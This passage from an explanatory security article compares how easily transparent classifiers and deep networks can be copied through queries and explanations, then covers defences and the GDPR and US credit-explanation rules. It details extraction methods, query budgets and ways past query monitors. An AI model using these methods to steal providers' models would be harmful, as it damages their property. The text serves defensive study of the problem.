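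In the earlier attack on the lender's tree, the queries showed only that the income cut-off lay between 28,000 and 31,999. One copy might put it at 28,500 and another at 31,500. Both would fit every answer the attacker received and agree on nearly all applicants, but they would give opposite decisions for anyone who earns 29,000 and owes 14,000. An attacker who cares about that applicant and still has access to the form can find out the lender's decision with one more query.

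## Whether transparent models are easier to copy than deep networks

Attackers can often copy simple classifiers with few queries and standard software. This suggests that transparency itself makes a model easy to copy, but the argument relies on four premises that each hold for only some transparent models. The premises are that a simple family contains fewer possible models, that its boundaries are easier to cover with queries, that explanations describe its members more faithfully, and that an attacker can easily train another member of the same family. Oksuz and colleagues come close to saying that transparency makes copying easy when they list low complexity among the conditions that help AUTOLYCUS.

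### Fewer possible models

If a family contains few models, a few answers are enough to rule out the wrong ones. Suppose a family $\mathcal{H}$ contains the target, and the attacker labels $m$ random inputs. A model that disagrees with the target on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs will match all $m$ answers with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The family has at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ such models, so the chance that any of them matches every answer is below $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this chance equal to $\delta$ gives

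$$m=\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

After $m$ queries, any model in the family that fits all the answers has a fidelity of at least $1-\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a family of about $2.7\times10^{43}$ models ($\ln|\mathcal{H}|=100$), about 2,060 queries are enough when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05.

The objection is that transparent families are not always small, even by this measure. With $d$ yes-or-no features and two classes, the number of trees with $L$ leaves is at most $C_{L-1}\,d^{\,L-1}\,2^{L}$, where $C_{L-1}$ (a Catalan number) counts the ways to arrange the branches. The table applies the bound to trees and to other models that store each number in 32 bits, again with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$:

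| Target | $\ln\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert$ | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, 20 leaves, 20 yes-or-no features | 92 | 1,900 |
| Logistic regression, 10 features | 244 | 4,940 |
| Tree, 200 leaves, 20 yes-or-no features | 1,002 | 20,100 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1,000 records, 10 features | 222,500 | 4.45 million |
| Neural network, 16,721 parameters | 370,900 | 7.4 million |

With 1,700 records, the nearest-neighbour classifier would need more queries than the neural network. Decision trees can also be very large. Oksuz and colleagues report that their trees for the Adult data were more than 20 levels deep, and a tree with 20 levels of tests can have over a million leaves.

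The bound is also a poor guide to how many queries an attacker needs, because it gives a number that is always enough when far fewer may do. An attacker with precise confidence scores needs 11 queries to copy the logistic regression in the table, while the bound gives 4,940. The gap can be even larger for neural networks. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) copied an image classifier with about 3.2 million parameters, for which the bound gives 1.4 billion queries. With 102,400 labels, two of their attacks produced copies that agreed with the classifier on 96.1 and 98.4 per cent of test images of handwritten digits. A large family can therefore contain models that are easy to copy on ordinary inputs.

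### Boundaries that are easier to cover

The premise about boundaries is correct for logistic regression. A two-class model has a single flat boundary, so an attacker who has located it accurately has no other boundary to find.

A decision tree can have leaves that very few inputs reach. If 0.1 per cent of inputs reach a particular leaf, the chance that 1,000 random queries all miss it is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

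Missing the leaf lowers the copy's fidelity by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly show in an ordinary test. But the copy is not functionally equivalent to the target, because it can be wrong on every input that reaches that leaf. The attacker needs about 3,000 random queries for a 95 per cent chance of reaching the leaf.

The problem gets worse with more rare leaves. If a tree has 20 leaves of this size, 1,000 random queries miss about seven of them on average and reach all 20 only about once in 10,000 attempts. The copy could still have a fidelity above 99 per cent, which would satisfy an attacker who wants a free loan-scoring model but not one who needs the target's exact decision on unusual applicants.

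Explanations do not remove this difficulty. Oksuz and colleagues acknowledge that AUTOLYCUS can miss rare cases that neither the explanations nor the attacker's own data represent well. Their copies of the decision tree on the Breast Cancer data did not improve when they raised the number of seeds per class from one to five, and they suggest that the search may have left some branches unexplored.

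### Explanations that fit the model better

Oksuz and colleagues also state that LIME's local explanations are more accurate and consistent for interpretable models than for neural networks. They do not measure this, and the claim is easier to defend for linear models than for trees. If a target's output is a sum with one term per feature, LIME can estimate each feature's effect separately. A tree's output can depend on a combination of features, which such a sum can't represent.

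The hypothetical lender's tree is a case in point. Suppose LIME explains the refusal of the applicant who earns 28,000 and owes 14,000, whose income falls in the lowest bin and whose debt falls in the highest. The tree refuses everyone in that debt bin who earns under 30,000. If four fifths of the incomes that LIME draws from the lowest bin are below that cut-off, its fitted model is approximately

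$$1.075-0.219\,z_1-0.219\,z_2$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal 1 when an input shares the applicant's income bin and debt bin. For the applicant, this gives an approval probability of about 0.64, compared with the tree's 0.20. The tree has only two tests, yet LIME's own local model would approve the person whose refusal it is supposed to explain. The explanation does correctly show that low income and high debt both count against the applicant.

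A more faithful explanation doesn't necessarily help the attacker either. In the tests by Magara and colleagues, SHAP rankings raised average fidelity for trees but lowered it for logistic regressions, which are easier to explain.

Some deep networks are easier to describe locally than a decision tree. Many deep networks are built from ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that such a network is exactly linear within each region where the same units are active. The gradient therefore describes the network perfectly until a unit switches on or off, whereas a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

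### Retraining within the same family

Fitting a decision tree or logistic regression to 1,000 labelled inputs takes about a second on an ordinary computer, and the attacker can try many settings without sending another query. Refitting a logistic regression to the same data produces almost the same model.

Neural network training is less repeatable than training simpler models. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues in which the attacker had the target's training data and all its training settings. The best copy still had a fidelity of only 93.4 per cent, because training depends on random starting weights, the order of the examples and small differences in hardware computation. This supports the premise that simple families are easier to reproduce by retraining, although 93.4 per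 cent isn't a general ceiling, since Moshruba and Parsa reached 98.4 per cent on handwritten digits.

An attacker who sees only labels cannot easily tell whether they come from a short list of rules or a deep network, and so may not know which family of model to train. An attacker who retrains can try several families on the same answers and keep the best surrogate, even if it belongs to a different family than the target. Exact attacks require the attacker to know the family, and those on deep networks also require the number of layers and the number of units in each.

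### AUTOLYCUS against small neural networks

Oksuz and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they also ran AUTOLYCUS on neural networks. Each network had a single hidden layer of 20 units, except the one for Breast Cancer, which had 100 because a 20-unit network classified only 22 per cent of tumours correctly. Swapping that network's two classes would have raised its accuracy to 78 per cent, so its training had clearly gone wrong.

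The results varied by dataset:

- **Breast Cancer:** Fidelity reached 100 per cent after 100 queries with both LIME and SHAP.
- **Adult and Nursery:** The LIME attack copied the networks about as closely as it copied random forests.
- **Mushroom:** Extra queries did little to improve the copy with LIME, and neither did changing more features at each step. The SHAP attack started with five times as many seeds and did better.

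The Breast Cancer network has about 3,200 parameters, far more than the 31 of a logistic regression on the same 30 features, yet the copy matched it on all of roughly 85 test tumours. This was the attack's best result, though, and if the network classified nearly every tumour as benign, a copy that always predicted "benign" would match it almost as often.

Oksuz and colleagues suggest that the decision boundaries of the neural network trained on Mushroom were too complex to copy with the number of queries used, and that inconsistent explanations may also have contributed. But their copies of naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers also improved slowly or not at all on Mushroom, with both explainers. Mushroom has 22 categorical features, and AUTOLYCUS changed only three at a time in the main experiments. The difficulty may therefore come from the data and the search rather than the network.

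These results are only weak evidence that transparent models are easier to copy than deep networks. The networks behaved similarly to the transparent targets, and they were not deep, since they had only one hidden layer.

### Random forests against single trees

A random forest is much harder to read than any one of its trees, so if transparency made models easier to copy, single trees should be easier to copy than forests. Magara and colleagues tested both on the same six datasets. The table, computed from their results, gives the fidelity of the forest copies minus that of the tree copies, in percentage points. The basic search changes random features by fixed steps and uses neither explanations nor bin edges.

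| Dataset | Basic search | AUTOLYCUS | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | +24.3 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Pendigits | +16.9 | +8.5 | +23.8 |
| Breast Cancer | +22.0 | +7.8 | +9.1 |
| Adult | +16.6 | +8.8 | +16.3 |
| Nursery | −0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Mushroom | −5.5 | −3.0 | −1.6 |

The forests were easier to copy than the single tree on all four datasets with continuous features, whichever attack Magara and colleagues used. On the two categorical datasets, the single tree was about as easy to copy or slightly easier. The average gap between the forests and the tree was largest in the basic search, so explanations did not cause it.

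The likely reason is that slightly different training examples can change a single tree a great deal, but in a forest the other trees outvote most such changes. Two forests trained on different examples therefore tend to agree more often than two trees do. On Adult, the forest may also predict the majority class more often than the tree does, which would make a mediocre copy of it score higher.

This comparison is about copying by retraining. Recovering every boundary of a forest exactly can be much harder than doing so for one tree, although Khouna and colleagues showed that a forest with thousands of nodes may have few distinct regions when the data has few features.

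### Copying deep networks by retraining

In the main experiment by Moshruba and Parsa, the targets had two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns in an image, and two more layers that combine the results. The attacker saw only labels and started with ten real images of each class. In the simplest attack, the attacker trained a surrogate, made an altered version of every image, queried the target on the new images and retrained the surrogate. Each round doubled the collection, so ten rounds turned 100 images into 102,400.

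The surrogate had the same architecture as the target. This attack gave 96.1 per cent agreement on handwritten digits, and another, which pushed each image towards a randomly chosen different class, gave 98.4 per cent. Moshruba and Parsa describe extraction as ineffective on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, even though the budget was the same and the target had almost the same architecture. The target was right on 80.2 per cent of the photographs, compared with 98.5 per cent of the digits. Magara and colleagues likewise found that the dataset affected fidelity more than the model family did among the simple classifiers they tested.

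The digit network does not look much harder to copy than a simple model. Tramèr and colleagues used 65,000 queries to copy a logistic regression for digits by retraining on labels, and got above 99.9 per cent agreement. Moshruba and Parsa used about one and a half times as many queries on a network with nearly 5,000 times as many parameters, and got a somewhat less faithful copy. The images and tests were different, so the comparison is rough, but the number of queries clearly did not grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

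More queries do not always produce a better copy. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tests attacks on graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as products that people buy together. In one group of attacks, fidelity rose quickly with the first queries and then levelled off. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) finds that fidelity can fall when an attacker trains a copy of a language model on 10,000 responses instead of fewer. Language models write text instead of choosing from a few labels, so their fidelity scores are not comparable with those for classifiers.

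### Recovering deep networks exactly

Solving for a deep network's parameters is much harder than training a rough copy. To recover the parameters of a ReLU network, an attacker looks for inputs at which a unit switches on or off. If the service returns precise scores, the attacker can find these inputs by querying points along a straight line through the input space and looking for a sudden change in the slope of the scores. Several such points for the same unit determine its weights, except for their overall sign and scale. The attacker then works out the sign, uses the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next one, and repeats the process.

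Foerster and colleagues recovered a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. Deeper layers were harder to recover because errors accumulated and the attack confused units in one layer with units in the next. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) addressed these problems in *Navigating the Deep* and attacked networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each.

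An attacker who sees only labels must first find the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between two inputs with different labels. They then follow the boundary until it bends, which happens where a unit switches on or off, and measure its direction on both sides. Measuring a direction requires a separate search for each of the 784 pixels. Ito and colleagues used about 265,000 queries per bend, and collected 20,000 bends for each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for each with six.

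*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from its predicted labels alone, but not the layers that follow them. The table compares these results, with parameter counts taken from the published architectures.

| Attack | Network | Parameters | Service returns | Queries |
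|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Digits, 8 layers of 8 units | 6,793 | Precise scores | 297 million |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8 layers of 8 units | 25,178 | Precise scores | 933 million |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, convolutional layers only | 2,572 | Labels | 2.1 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Digits, 4 layers of 16 units | 13,546 | Labels | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Digits, 6 layers of 16 units | 14,090 | Labels | 106 billion |

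Even these copies are not perfect. On the digit network, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.68 per cent of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy had every weight it needed for only about 75 per cent of inputs, because a few missing weights can affect many predictions. On a digit network with 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh of eight hidden layers.

Ito and colleagues recovered every unit except those that were active on at most 1 per cent of random inputs. Their copies agreed with the four-layer digit network on 98.5 per cent of 100,000 test inputs and with the six-layer network on 99.9 per cent, but these inputs were random noise, not pictures of digits. The researchers suggest that the missed units may account for some of the remaining disagreements, so rarely active units cause a similar problem in a network to rarely reached leaves in a tree.

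High agreement does not prove that an attacker has recovered the model's parameters, a distinction that Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extraction meets Distillation*. Their reconstruction combined training on labels with access to the network's gradients, hidden activations and parameters, which an outside attacker would not have.

The query counts would be a serious obstacle on a real service. Tramèr and colleagues measured a delay of about a tenth of a second per query at Amazon in 2016. Sending 5.3 billion queries one after another at that speed would take about 17 years, and they would cost about $2.7 million at Google's minimum price at the time. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to recover the boundary of a two-class logistic regression from labels.

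Logistic regression is far easier to recover exactly than even a small deep network, and so is naive Bayes when the service returns usable scores. Some transparent models lack this advantage. Path finding often copied decision trees poorly when the service returned only labels, and an attacker cannot determine from labels alone exactly which records a nearest-neighbour classifier stores.

### Interpretable or merely small

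The models that are easiest to recover exactly have few parameters and a regular structure. They also happen to be readable, but that is a separate property. Suppose the lender replaced "income" and "debt" on its form with the codes A17 and B42. A loan officer could no longer understand the tree, but an attacker who knew the permitted ranges would need the same number of queries as before. A logistic regression with 1,000 obscurely named features would be practically unreadable, yet 1,001 precise scores could be enough to solve for it.

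Readable models can also be large. A nearest-neighbour classifier that stores a million records can still show the five most similar past cases as the reason for a decision. Anyone can follow a single path through a deep tree, but an attacker must find every path to copy the whole tree. A fair test of whether transparency affects how easily a model can be copied would compare readable and unreadable models of similar size, trained on the same data and attacked with the same access, but none of the experiments described here makes that comparison.

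In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that companies profit from keeping black-box models secret. A company that charges for each prediction could lose this income if customers had an interpretable model they could apply themselves. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending that was about as accurate as a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences.

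That argument concerns customers who can see the model, whereas an extraction attacker sees only its answers. A company can keep a simple model secret, as the hypothetical lender does, but the model's small size may make it easy to copy through queries. A more complicated model would be harder to recover exactly, but it would give less protection against a competitor who only wants accurate predictions. If a few rules predict as well as the complicated model, the competitor can train a simple surrogate on its answers without recovering its parameters.

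## Defences and what they cost

A provider who wants to keep using a simple model can make it harder to copy, for instance by returning less information with each answer, adding noise or limiting queries. Most of these measures also affect customers who only want a prediction and a reason for it.

### Withholding bin edges

The easiest defence for a service that uses LIME is to return the feature weights without the intervals. The applicant with an income of 28,000 would still learn that a low income counted against them, but would no longer see the line "income ≤ 32,000". Without the intervals, AUTOLYCUS has no interval boundaries to step past. On the crop data, Magara and colleagues found that its fidelity fell from 80.4 to 39.5 per cent for logistic regression and from 77.6 to 39.7 per cent for the decision tree.

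CUTPURSE, which relies on the attacker's own grid, reached 91.6 and 89.9 per cent on the same two targets. The table gives mean fidelity in per cent over the five model families, computed from the published results:

| Dataset | AUTOLYCUS, edges returned | AUTOLYCUS, edges withheld | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 77.5 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
| Pendigits | 59.5 | 51.9 | 72.4 |
| Breast Cancer | 73.2 | 71.9 | 79.3 |
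| Adult | 80.4 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Nursery | 89.0 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| Mushroom | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 |

Withholding the edges clearly worsens AUTOLYCUS's results on two datasets and lowers them by less than 1.5 points on each of the others. On the four datasets with continuous features, an attacker who switches to CUTPURSE does better than AUTOLYCUS did with the edges.

Withholding confidence scores as well would probably achieve little, even though CUTPURSE uses them to filter its first few queries. An attacker who changes random features along a grid they built themselves needs only labels, and does about as well on average as AUTOLYCUS does with the service's edges.

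Honest users lose little, because LIME's default edges never told the applicant what income would have changed the decision.

### Adding noise

Oksuz and colleagues tested AUTOLYCUS against noise based on differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence a published result. A smaller value of the parameter $\varepsilon$ means more noise.

The first defence tested was adding noise to the target's training data, with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and about 1.1. This did not hinder the attack, because training on noisy data produces a slightly different target, which the attacker copies instead. The tested range is narrow, but stronger noise would have the same weakness and would also make the target less accurate for everyone who relies on it.

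They then added Laplace noise, centred on zero, to each of LIME's bin edges. To decide how much, they removed as many training records as the attacker had queries and measured the largest resulting shift $\sigma$ in an edge. They set the average size of the noise to $\sigma/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and fresh noise for every query, the attack on the crop data worked *better* than without any defence.

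The earlier attack on the hypothetical lender's tree shows how this can happen. The attacker had found that the income cut-off lay between 28,000 and 31,999, but could not narrow the range because the only nearby edge was at 32,000. Suppose noise moves this edge to 29,400 in one explanation and 30,600 in another. This gives the attacker two new incomes to query with the same debts, 29,401 and 30,601. The lender refuses the first and approves the second. Because these labels are still correct, the cut-off must lie within a range of 1,200.

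Oksuz and colleagues also tried drawing the noise once and keeping it fixed, which improved the attack too, but by much less. A fixed set of wrong edges is still a grid, and tests by Magara and colleagues suggest that the exact position of the edges hardly matters.

Enough noise stops the attack, but Oksuz and colleagues found that it damages the explanations more than the copying. Some of the edges became mathematically impossible. Suppose $\sigma$ is 500 for the lender's income edges at 32,000 and 45,000. With $\varepsilon=1$, the noise almost never reverses the order of the two edges. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the noise has an average size of 10,000 and reverses them about 22 per cent of the time. The explanation could then tell an applicant that their income is above 41,000 and below 38,000.

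Oksuz and colleagues argue, without an experiment, that adding noise to SHAP explanations would not help much. The noise could change which features rank highest, but over many queries the attacker would still vary the important ones. A stronger reason is that even noise that scrambled a ranking completely would only leave AUTOLYCUS choosing features at random, and in the comparison of rankings with random choice, it did no worse on average that way.

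Adding noise to explanations interferes with attacks that calculate a logistic regression's weights from the SHAP values for two inputs. If the noise in each SHAP value has a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker can estimate a feature's weight to within about 0.14 from inputs that differ by 1 in that feature, and to within about 0.014 from inputs that differ by 10. To stop the attack, the noise has to be large compared with the biggest SHAP value the attacker can produce, and noise that large would obscure the explanations given to ordinary applicants.

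Defences applied to other explanations have had mixed results. Oksuz and colleagues report in their 2026 review that one simple distortion of image explanations changed an attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. Differentially private counterfactuals were more effective, reducing extraction towards the level reached without counterfactuals while remaining somewhat useful to users.

A provider can also distort the predictions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* covers several ways to do this and warns that they need careful calibration to keep the service useful. Suppose the lender's form gave the wrong label one time in ten. An attacker who sent every input five times and took the majority answer would be wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. The lender could prevent this by always repeating its first answer, but then a tenth of genuine applicants would get a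 wrong decision that applying again would not correct.

### Giving true but narrow reasons

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* takes a different approach, called Faithful Defense, for models that consist of if-then rules. The owner gives the refused person the rule that applied to them, plus a few further conditions that they also happen to meet. Everyone who fits the longer description is still refused, so the reason is true, but it covers fewer people and reveals less of the model. If $r$ is the rule and $a$ the added conditions, the method looks for

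$$\min_{a}\ \text{supp}(r\cup a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |a|\le l$$

where supp counts the training records that meet every condition and $l$ is the largest number of conditions the owner may add.

With $l=2$, the lender might tell the refused applicant that it refuses people with incomes between 25,000 and 30,000 and debts between 10,000 and 15,000. Only the limits at 30,000 and 10,000 are real. But an attacker can find this out with four queries, one just past each limit, because only the real limits change the decision. The applicant may be worse off than the attacker, since the explanation seems to imply that owing more than 15,000 would help.

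The published tests used larger rule sets for three credit datasets and allowed the attacker 2,000 queries. On two of them, copies made under this defence usually disagreed with the target more often than copies made when the owner gave the plain rule or padded it with random conditions. In some cases, the explanations helped the attacker hardly more than no explanation would have. The defence's benefit was less clear on the third dataset.

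When the attacker changed one feature at a time, Faithful Defense protected the model at least as well as LIME for about the first 1,000 queries. After that it was sometimes slightly worse, because its explanations are true rules that an attacker can add directly to the copy. LIME's explanations help the attacker less because many of them are wrong. On the FICO credit-risk data, 19.8 per cent of the people the target model accepted matched at least one of LIME's reasons for refusal.

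### Rounding or removing confidence scores

If rounding changes a confidence score $p$ by $\Delta p$, the log-odds used in equation solving change by roughly

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p(1-p)}$$

Rounding to two decimals changes a score by at most 0.005. The resulting error in the log-odds is up to 0.02 when $p$ is 0.5, but about 0.5 when $p$ is 0.99. Scores above 0.995 become 1.00 and give no equation.

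For the example target with weights of 2 and −1, an attacker who sees scores rounded to two decimals recovers weights of 1.95 and −0.98. With one decimal, the recovered weights are 1.79 and −0.81, and the copy's boundary is tilted by only about two degrees. Models with many features are more sensitive to rounding, but the attacker can avoid extreme scores and collect more equations than there are unknowns, so that the errors partly cancel. Rounding makes equation solving slower and less exact but does not prevent it.

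Rounding can do more damage to path finding, which uses scores to tell the leaves of a tree apart. If two leaves have scores of 0.8312 and 0.8347, rounding to two decimal places turns both into 0.83, and the attacker can no longer see when an input has moved from one leaf to the other.

Removing the scores forces an attacker copying a two-class logistic regression to search for the decision boundary, which took about 50 times as many queries in the 2016 tests. But neither removing nor rounding the scores affects an attack that retrains on labels. Rounding a score from 0.622 to 0.6 doesn't change the label, so AUTOLYCUS builds the same training set.

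Rounding or withholding scores hurts the customers who use them. A bank that wants to review borderline cases by hand cannot tell 0.16 from 0.24 if both appear as 0.2, and without scores it cannot identify borderline cases at all. The provider must also ensure that SHAP values do not reveal the withheld scores.

### Query limits and monitoring

Oksuz and colleagues concede that query budgets can slow AUTOLYCUS down. The protection a budget gives depends on the model. A cap of 1,000 queries would stop path finding on a large tree, but an attacker needs only 11 precise scores to copy a logistic regression with ten features, and no business customer would accept a limit that low. An attacker can also open several accounts to get around a cap.

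A provider can instead estimate how much each customer has learned. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) proposes two ways to do this for decision trees. In the first, the provider trains a tree on a customer's queries and answers, then compares how well this tree and the original sort validation records into their true classes. In the second, the provider draws the smallest box around the customer's queries in each leaf and calculates the share of each class's total volume that these boxes fill. It then weights each class by its share of the training data.

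In one experiment, ten attackers simultaneously ran path-finding attacks on a tree that predicts happiness from survey answers. After 1,000 queries from each attacker, the monitor put the best-informed attacker's knowledge at 28 per cent, the combined knowledge of the best-informed three at 51 per cent and that of the best-informed five at 69 per cent. The monitor identifies the group of customers with the most combined knowledge, but it cannot detect whether they are working together, so five busy and unconnected customers could trigger the same warning.

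The volume method can also miss a complete copy. Suppose an attacker starts from one refused applicant, finds both of the lender's cut-offs by changing income and debt separately, and assumes that the lender approves everyone else. The queries span nearly the whole refusal leaf, but in the approving leaves they lie along straight lines and cover no area. Refusals make up 5 per cent of the training data, so the monitor reports only 5 per cent coverage, although the attacker has copied the entire tree.

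Other monitors look for unusual patterns in the queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a batch of 1,500 text queries with past traffic by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=E\,k(x,x')+E\,k(y,y')-2E\,k(x,y)$$

Here $k$ is the similarity between two queries, $x$ and $x'$ come from past traffic, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the new batch. The value is near zero if new queries resemble past ones as much as they resemble each other. The test flagged every batch that came entirely from an attacker and 0.3 per cent of harmless batches. It also flagged 59 per cent of batches in which only 5 per cent of the queries were attacks. PRADA, an older detector adapted to the same task, flagged 77.8 per cent of the pure attack batches and 7.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

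The same kind of test did worse on real chat traffic, which changes from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured false alarms in 11.6 per cent of weeks, although the thresholds were meant to allow only 1 per cent. A detector designed to cope with such changes caught simple campaigns spread over 50 accounts in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with about 2 per cent false alarms, but those accounts made up at least 14 per cent of all those monitored. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive.

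Monitoring can flag honest customers as attackers. When Khilar simulated groups of accounts running a standard maths test on the model, the monitor flagged them in 79 to 80 per cent of cases, as often as it flagged real extraction.

These results come from language-model services. Simple classifiers are probably harder to protect this way, because most of the AUTOLYCUS and CUTPURSE attacks use fewer queries in total than a single batch of 1,500. AUTOLYCUS queries do form a recognisable pattern, since many differ from an earlier query in only one feature, but a mortgage adviser who tries different incomes for a client produces the same pattern.

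### Recognising a copy afterwards

Fingerprinting may help an owner prove that a model was copied, but it does not prevent copying. The owner keeps a set of inputs on which the target model gives unusual answers, such as mistakes, and checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. Honest users lose nothing, because the service's answers stay the same. Watermarking works similarly, but the service deliberately gives wrong answers to a few inputs, so some customers may receive them.

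Oksuz and colleagues leave fingerprinting of AUTOLYCUS copies to future work. Fingerprinting simple models is difficult because a competitor who trained a small tree on its own loan records might well arrive at nearly the same two tests as the lender, mistakes included. A mediocre copy may also not reproduce enough of the target's mistakes to stand out. Logistic regression offers better evidence if the suspect service returns precise scores, because the owner can then solve for the suspect model's weights. A match to many decimal places would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

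### How much a provider may withhold

European Union law limits how much information a lender can withhold to protect its model. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which arose after a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

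An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the credit company to disclose its formula, the value it had given the person scored on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. Unlike LIME's default edges, these intervals are part of the model, and an attacker could use them directly. The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (CMS, 2025) summarises this as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet the requirement.

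The judgment adds that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, one of the kinds most useful to an attacker. But the judgment does not require the nearest input with a different outcome. The lender could tell the refused applicant that it would have approved them with debts of 8,000, which is true and useful but does not disclose the cut-off at 10,000.

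A company that considers the required information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, even where a human makes the final decision, but only if other EU law does not already provide the right. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). It is debatable whether the postponement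 also applies to Article 86, because the article is outside the chapter that sets out those duties but depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons, which the lender gives in an adverse-action notice. Under the implementing rules, the lender must give the principal reasons but need not disclose the model or the change that would have led to approval. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* quotes the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as saying in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not diminish the right to these reasons. The paper concludes that the law requires completely faithful explanations. The statute's wording does not go that far, but a notice that named the wrong reasons would clearly violate it.

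An adverse-action notice, which briefly lists a lender's main reasons for a decision such as refusing credit, is close to an attribution ranking without weights or bin edges. Such rankings gave AUTOLYCUS no advantage on average over random choice, so a lender can send the notice with little risk to its model, provided the ranking reflects how the model really works.

The European and American rights belong only to people about whom a lender has made a decision. The competitor who fills in the form for a thousand made-up applicants has no such right, so the lender could remove explanations from the public form and send them only to applicants whose identity it has checked. Oksuz and colleagues note that Allana and colleagues similarly recommend restricting access to explanations by role. The competitor would still receive a thousand labels, which are more than enough to copy a tree with two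 tests.
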